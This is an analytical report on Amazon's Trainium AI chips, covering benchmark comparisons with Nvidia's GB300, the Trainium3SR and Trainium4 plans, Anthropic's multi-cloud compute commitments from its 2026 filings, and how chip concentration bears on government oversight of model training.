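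Perloff reported in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that the better software was leading smaller developers to consider moving more work to Trainium. Uber is testing Trainium3 for training, according to Schultz. Amazon says that Odyssey, a startup whose models simulate physical scenes, achieved 80 percent utilization when training on Trainium, against an industry average of 40 to 50 percent. Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. But Amazon chooses which customers it writes about, and a test like Uber's is a much smaller commitment than Anthropic's.

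The Information noted that Bedrock customers choose a model and Amazon chooses the chip that runs it, so Trainium's large share of the work on Bedrock is also weak evidence of what customers prefer.

### Trainium3

Amazon first switched on a Trainium3 chip in August 2025 and began renting the chips out on December 2, when it had installed them in only a few data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025). TSMC makes the chips on a 3-nanometer process, which fits more circuits into the same area than the process used for Trainium2.

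| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 1.3 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 1.9 times |
| HBM | 96 GB | 144 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| Chips in the largest UltraServer | 64 | 144 | 2.25 times |

The 16-bit speed is almost unchanged, so developers have to use 8-bit formats to get most of the arithmetic speedup. Running a model at 4 bits saves memory but does not make the arithmetic faster.

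The largest UltraServer reaches 362 petaflops at 8 bits, more than four times its predecessor's speed. It has 20.7 terabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 700 terabytes a second. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, describe two versions, one made of two 32-chip racks and the other of two 72-chip racks.

Amazon also changed how the chips connect. In a Trainium2 UltraServer, data may have to pass through several chips to reach a distant one. Trainium3 UltraServers run NeuronLink through switches, which shorten these routes. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The experts are on different chips, and each token may need a different set, so any chip may need to send data to any other. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* lists training large models as another task that benefits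 from the shorter delays.

Beyond the UltraServer, Amazon says it can join up to a million Trainium3 chips in one cluster, ten times the previous limit.

### The test against Nvidia's GB300

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis published the first Trainium3 results on AgentX, its open-source inference benchmark (Faisal 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). AgentX replays recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The first dataset came from 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Much of the input repeats from one request to the next, so a server that has kept its earlier intermediate results can reuse them. This works for more than 95 percent of the input, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*.

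SemiAnalysis compared Trainium3 mainly with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs. The test model was GLM-5.2/5.3, which has 744 billion weights and comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran at 4 bits on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. SemiAnalysis measured tokens per dollar at different speeds per user, where speed means the speed that at least 90 percent of requests reached. It estimated that each chip costs $1.05 an hour to own and run for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300.

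| Tokens a second per user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar, relative to GB300 | Implied tokens per chip, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

With the difference in cost removed, as in the last column, the two chips produce about the same amount, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from its lower price. The 4 percent lead in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) matches the best result in that column.

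Even so, equal output is impressive for a chip with about 60 percent of the GB300's memory bandwidth. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the chip's design as well as its price. In their smaller tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. SemiAnalysis also credits Amazon's method of spreading a model's experts across many chips.

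Nvidia's system started its answers sooner. For the slowest tenth of requests, the first token took at least 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 on the GB300, with both at peak performance. At 250 tokens a second, the median answer takes only 1.8 seconds to produce, so these users waited longer for the first token than for the rest of the answer. The delays add up for an agent, which may make hundreds of requests one after another. Chen and colleagues still found Trainium3 very competitive on total response time.

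The dollar figures estimate what a very large cloud company pays to own the chips, so they are most useful to Amazon. For the GB300, that cost includes Nvidia's profit. AWS customers pay a rental price, which includes Amazon's profit too. If AWS charged about twice its cost for Trainium3 and rented out the GB300 at cost, most of Trainium3's advantage would disappear.

Amazon submitted the results, and SemiAnalysis labeled them a preview that might change. Annapurna's engineers, including Bshara and Diamant, also helped the firm check its smaller tests. Such help is reasonable for a new chip, but customers without it may get worse performance. The benchmark covers one model and one kind of work, and it does not measure training, long-term reliability or the effort of moving software from CUDA.

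In SemiAnalysis's comparison, only Nvidia's newer system, Vera Rubin, beat Trainium3 on performance per dollar. By Nvidia's own numbers, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

### Rival chips

Google, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators too. The table uses the makers' published figures for single chips, without sparse arithmetic:

| Chip | Peak speed at 8 bits | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
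|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 petaflops | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (in the GB300) | 5 petaflops | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 petaflops | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 4.6 petaflops | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 5 petaflops | 216 GB | 7 TB/s |
| Meta MTIA 300 | 1.2 petaflops | 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s |

Trainium3 has the least memory and the lowest bandwidth of the six, and only Meta's chip, built mainly for recommendation systems, is slower. Amazon makes up for this by using more chips. According to 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, one Trainium3 has about half the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell Ultra GPU, but a 144-chip UltraServer is slightly faster than a 72-GPU GB300 system. This works as long as each chip is cheap and the network between them is fast.

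### Trainium3SR and Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system that splits inference between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 handles prefill and passes its intermediate results to a new chip, which keeps its data in SRAM to speed up decode.

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new open-weight model. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone, more than twice the usual speed for models of similar ability. With both chips, it produces up to 2,200.

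Ergo's size shows why this is difficult. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per weight, those 55 billion weights take up 55 gigabytes. A system that reads them anew for every token needs 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth to reach 400 tokens a second, which is the full bandwidth of four or five Trainium3 chips. To reach 2,200 tokens a second, it needs 121 terabytes a second, or about 25 chips, before counting delays between chips. Software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together can reduce the requirement.

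SRAM can supply data at such rates, but it takes up much more silicon than HBM for the same amount of data. Ergo's weights would fill 1.1 terabytes at 8 bits, so keeping them all in SRAM would take a great many chips. Amazon's figures are for speed, and the cost per token could be much higher than on Trainium3 alone. Customers may pay more to have an agent finish quickly, but probably not to run large jobs overnight. So far Trainium3SR is available only in a limited preview.

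Amazon trained the first generation of Nova, its own family of models sold on Bedrock, on both the original Trainium and Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs.

### Trainium4

Trainium4 is due in 2027. Amazon announced it in December 2025 with targets of at least six times Trainium3's speed at 4 bits, three times its speed at 8 bits and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later Amazon raised the main speed target to ten times Trainium3's, according to Sina's *亚马逊推出Trainium3SR芯片，加速AI推理，Trainium4算力目标提升至10倍* (2026). If that target still refers to 4-bit arithmetic, it is about 25 petaflops per chip. Part of the gain comes from fixing Trainium3's weakness at 4 bits.

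The new chip will also support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to its own. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* describes this as a way to combine Trainium and Nvidia GPUs in one system. A customer could keep its CUDA programs on the GPUs and move only some of its work to Trainium.

### Who makes the chips

Annapurna relies on a design partner to help turn its circuits into a physical layout that a factory can make, and to prepare each chip for production. Marvell, an American chip company, did much of this work for Trainium2, while Taiwan's Alchip has been the main partner on Trainium3. Marvell also sells Amazon networking and optical components under a five-year agreement from December 2024. TSMC makes the processors and mounts them beside the HBM, which Amazon has to buy from memory makers.

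Designing its own chips does not protect Amazon from shortages, because it depends on TSMC for manufacturing and packaging, as Nvidia and Google do, and all three compete for HBM from the same few suppliers. In an article on longform.social, Bickley, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, described supply in 2026 as "sold out across the board" and cited reports that half of the AI data center capacity planned for the year would not be built in time. Trainium3SR may help a little, since a decode chip that keeps its data in SRAM needs less HBM, though it uses more of TSMC's capacity.

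## Anthropic's suppliers and Amazon's chip sales in 2026

By April 2026, demand for Claude was straining Anthropic's servers, and consumer growth was making the service less reliable at peak hours. That month, Anthropic signed a much larger agreement with Amazon. By November, it had promised even more money to Google and was renting Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX.

### The April agreement

Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, more than twice what the Indiana campus is expected to draw when finished. Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was due to come online by the end of 2026. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations, and includes what Amazon described as tens of millions of Graviton processor cores. Amazon invested $5 billion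 immediately and offered up to $20 billion more.

Anthropic has to spend Amazon's new investment at AWS, but it remained free to buy elsewhere, and within months it had done so on a huge scale. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* therefore overstates the deal's effect when it describes it as locking Anthropic into Trainium.

The 5 gigawatts are an upper limit. To use all of them for most of the decade, Anthropic would probably have to pay far more than it has committed. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour for each Trainium3 chip, with no profit for Amazon, $110 billion would pay for about 1.2 million chips for ten years. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw only 2.4 gigawatts.

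### What Anthropic has to pay

The exact terms became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market. It filed its prospectus, called an S-1, on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The amended filing contains minimum commitments to three cloud companies, as listed by Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
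|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft were the same in the October version.

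With some exceptions, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that covers capacity Microsoft has not delivered.

Anthropic's own customers are much freer to cut back. Most of its revenue depends on how much they use Claude, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

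Buying too little computing capacity is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. That was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. In December 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and might be unable to pay for it if it bought too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

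Anthropic can pay its commitments for the 12 months after September 2026, which total $70.7 billion, from the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. But most of its commitments are due later, when its revenue is much harder to predict.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's total commitments at between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. Fortune published two of the lower totals on the day of the October filing, one from Kahn and one from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

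| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud computing |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of computing deals, plus an estimate for extra TPUs |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases in the November 10 amendment |

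Leases explain much of the gap. Another part is the expected cost of extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic puts at $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and how it is used. The October filing also left the overall totals blank, so reporters had to add up the parts.

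The totals also mix firm commitments with less certain ones. Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which implies $120.5 billion for SpaceX. That is the most Anthropic could spend with SpaceX, and either company can end the arrangement in 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments in the November 2 filing either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated.

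Amazon's $110 billion is about 12 percent of the latest total, but it is firmer than much of the rest. Anthropic has also run Claude on Amazon's chips for years.

### Four kinds of chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns work across these chips and across clouds. Anthropic says this software took years of significant investment, lowers costs, and reduces dependence on any one supplier. For example, Anthropic can put more work on TPUs if Trainium4 is late. Because Anthropic has this option, Amazon also has to keep its prices competitive with Google's.

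To keep this freedom, Anthropic's engineers have to write and tune kernels for each kind of chip and check that Claude behaves the same on all of them. A small developer could hardly afford this work, but Anthropic can spread the cost over a computing bill of $9.9 billion a quarter.

Much of this computing brings in no immediate revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If sales slowed, Anthropic could cut research without immediately losing customers, but it would still owe Amazon the minimum.

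Anthropic gets Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, they cost about $3.1 billion a month, an annual rate more than three times the yearly average of the Amazon minimum. Starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, either company can give 90 days' notice to end it. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). With that notice, SpaceX could withdraw the GPUs before replacements are ready, and Anthropic would need its Trainium capacity even more.

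Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies in general. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract for capacity at a campus in West Virginia, which also avoids the big cloud companies.

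Even with these arrangements, Anthropic owns far less infrastructure than Amazon. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The chip designer Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and may provide up to $42 billion in financing. Anthropic also reportedly has its own chip project. If it succeeds, Annapurna would have to compete with its most important customer, though probably not soon, because chips take years to develop.

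### Supplier, investor, competitor and customer

In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short. They might also learn things about its business that help them compete. All three have invested in Anthropic and use its models.

They also sell Claude through cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). So Anthropic depends on these companies for sales as well as chips. On Bedrock, Claude now also competes with OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

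Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the October filing and could provide up to $15 billion more. The additional money becomes available $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon. Amazon's further investment therefore depends partly on Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centers, an arrangement close to the "circular spending" that FTC staff described in 2025.

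*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, found that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. Amazon's paper gain of about $220 billion is twice what Anthropic has promised to pay it over ten years. The valuation is uncertain, however. Amazon valued the convertible notes in its holding at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day.

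Amazon is therefore exposed to Anthropic both as its investor and as its supplier. If Claude lost customers, Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic would fall in value, and Anthropic might struggle to pay for the data centers Amazon had built for it.

Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic in return. Its Anthropic shares carry no votes, and it may not own more than 12 percent of the company unless it waives the limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon's influence comes mainly from the chips, money and customers it provides.

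### How large is Amazon's chip business?

Annapurna still sells almost entirely through AWS. But in December 2025 Amazon created a separate chip group under Peter DeSantis, which makes sense for a business that plans to sell chips outside Amazon's cloud.

Three large numbers from Andy Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, describe different things:

- The chip business had revenue at a rate of $25 billion a year in mid-2026. This includes Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, so it is not a measure of AI chip sales. Customers rent servers rather than chips, and Amazon has to decide how much of the rent to credit to the chip.
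- Customers had made $225 billion in commitments. This is future business, which becomes revenue only as Amazon delivers the capacity.
- Amazon's capital spending is about $220 billion a year. This pays for buildings, power equipment, other companies' chips and Amazon's warehouses, as well as Annapurna's products.

The chips' annual revenue rate is about 14 percent of AWS's, which Amazon (2026) put at $184 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, or roughly 44 percent of the chip revenue. The real share could be higher or lower because Anthropic's payments will be uneven and also cover services other than chips.

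The $225 billion depends heavily on very few customers. If it includes Anthropic's entire minimum, Anthropic accounts for almost half. OpenAI has also committed to using Trainium, and Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI came two months before the April agreement with Anthropic. Since most other large customers are only testing Trainium or using it for part of their work, OpenAI probably accounts for much of the rest. AWS as a whole depends less on Anthropic, whose minimum equals about 19 percent of AWS's $578 billion backlog of signed business.

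In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in cash, but it had a cash outflow of $42.4 billion after paying for property and equipment. That implies it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, close to Jassy's figure. Amazon attributes most of the recent increase in this spending to AI. AWS is very profitable, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, but that figure includes only a small part of the cost of the newest data centers, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

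### Trainium outside Amazon's cloud

Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. Until now, companies had to rent the chips from AWS, in data centers Amazon had paid for. A buyer with its own data center would pay for the building and power, and Amazon would get its money back sooner.

Anthropic Direct is one obvious place for the chips, because Anthropic already has the kernels and could run the chips in data centers that no cloud company controls. Other AI developers might prefer to buy chips from Amazon if they do not want to rent from a company that sells competing models.

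Outside sales would also weaken the lock-in that worried the FTC's staff. If other clouds offered Trainium, a developer could leave AWS and keep using its Trainium software. But Annapurna could gain customers that AWS would never have had.

The main difficulty is that while TSMC's capacity and HBM are scarce, each Trainium Amazon sells to an outside buyer leaves one fewer to rent to Anthropic and OpenAI or use for Bedrock. Buyers will also need much more help than AWS customers, for whom Amazon's staff now install the servers, run the network and replace failed parts.

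### Oversight and concentration of power

Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips in a few data centers, so a government that wants to know who could train one needs to ask only a few companies. AWS knows which customers are renting large Trainium clusters and can cut off their access. Inspecting a data center campus in Indiana is also far easier than finding thousands of small groups of computers.

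The same arrangement gives Amazon the power over scarce chips that worried the FTC's staff. Rules that rely on cloud companies to watch their customers would give those companies even more information about their competitors. A government could reduce this problem by having an independent agency collect the information. Amazon would then report the size and use of its clusters without seeing anyone else's reports.

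Outsiders cannot use public filings to work out who controls how much computing power. Cape Fear Advisors looked at 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their 2026 filings. The one with Amazon was among the four. Google's parent company described its customer only as "a private company". The companies may still have followed every disclosure rule, since those rules exist to inform investors.

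Sales outside AWS would spread control of the chips among more owners and make oversight harder. Amazon would know who bought the chips, but not necessarily what the buyer was training or whether it had moved them. Amazon could still withhold repairs and new versions of the Neuron software, although a buyer could keep using the version it had. A government that wanted to track the chips would have to deal with each owner or require Amazon to record where they go.

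A cluster's size limits how much training its user can do, but the user may devote much of that capacity to smaller experiments or to serving customers.

Project Rainier's half a million Trainium2 chips, working at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine days, or about 40 such runs in a year. An inspector who knew only the size of the cluster could not tell whether Anthropic had used it for one giant training run, dozens of smaller ones, or mostly for answering customers' questions.
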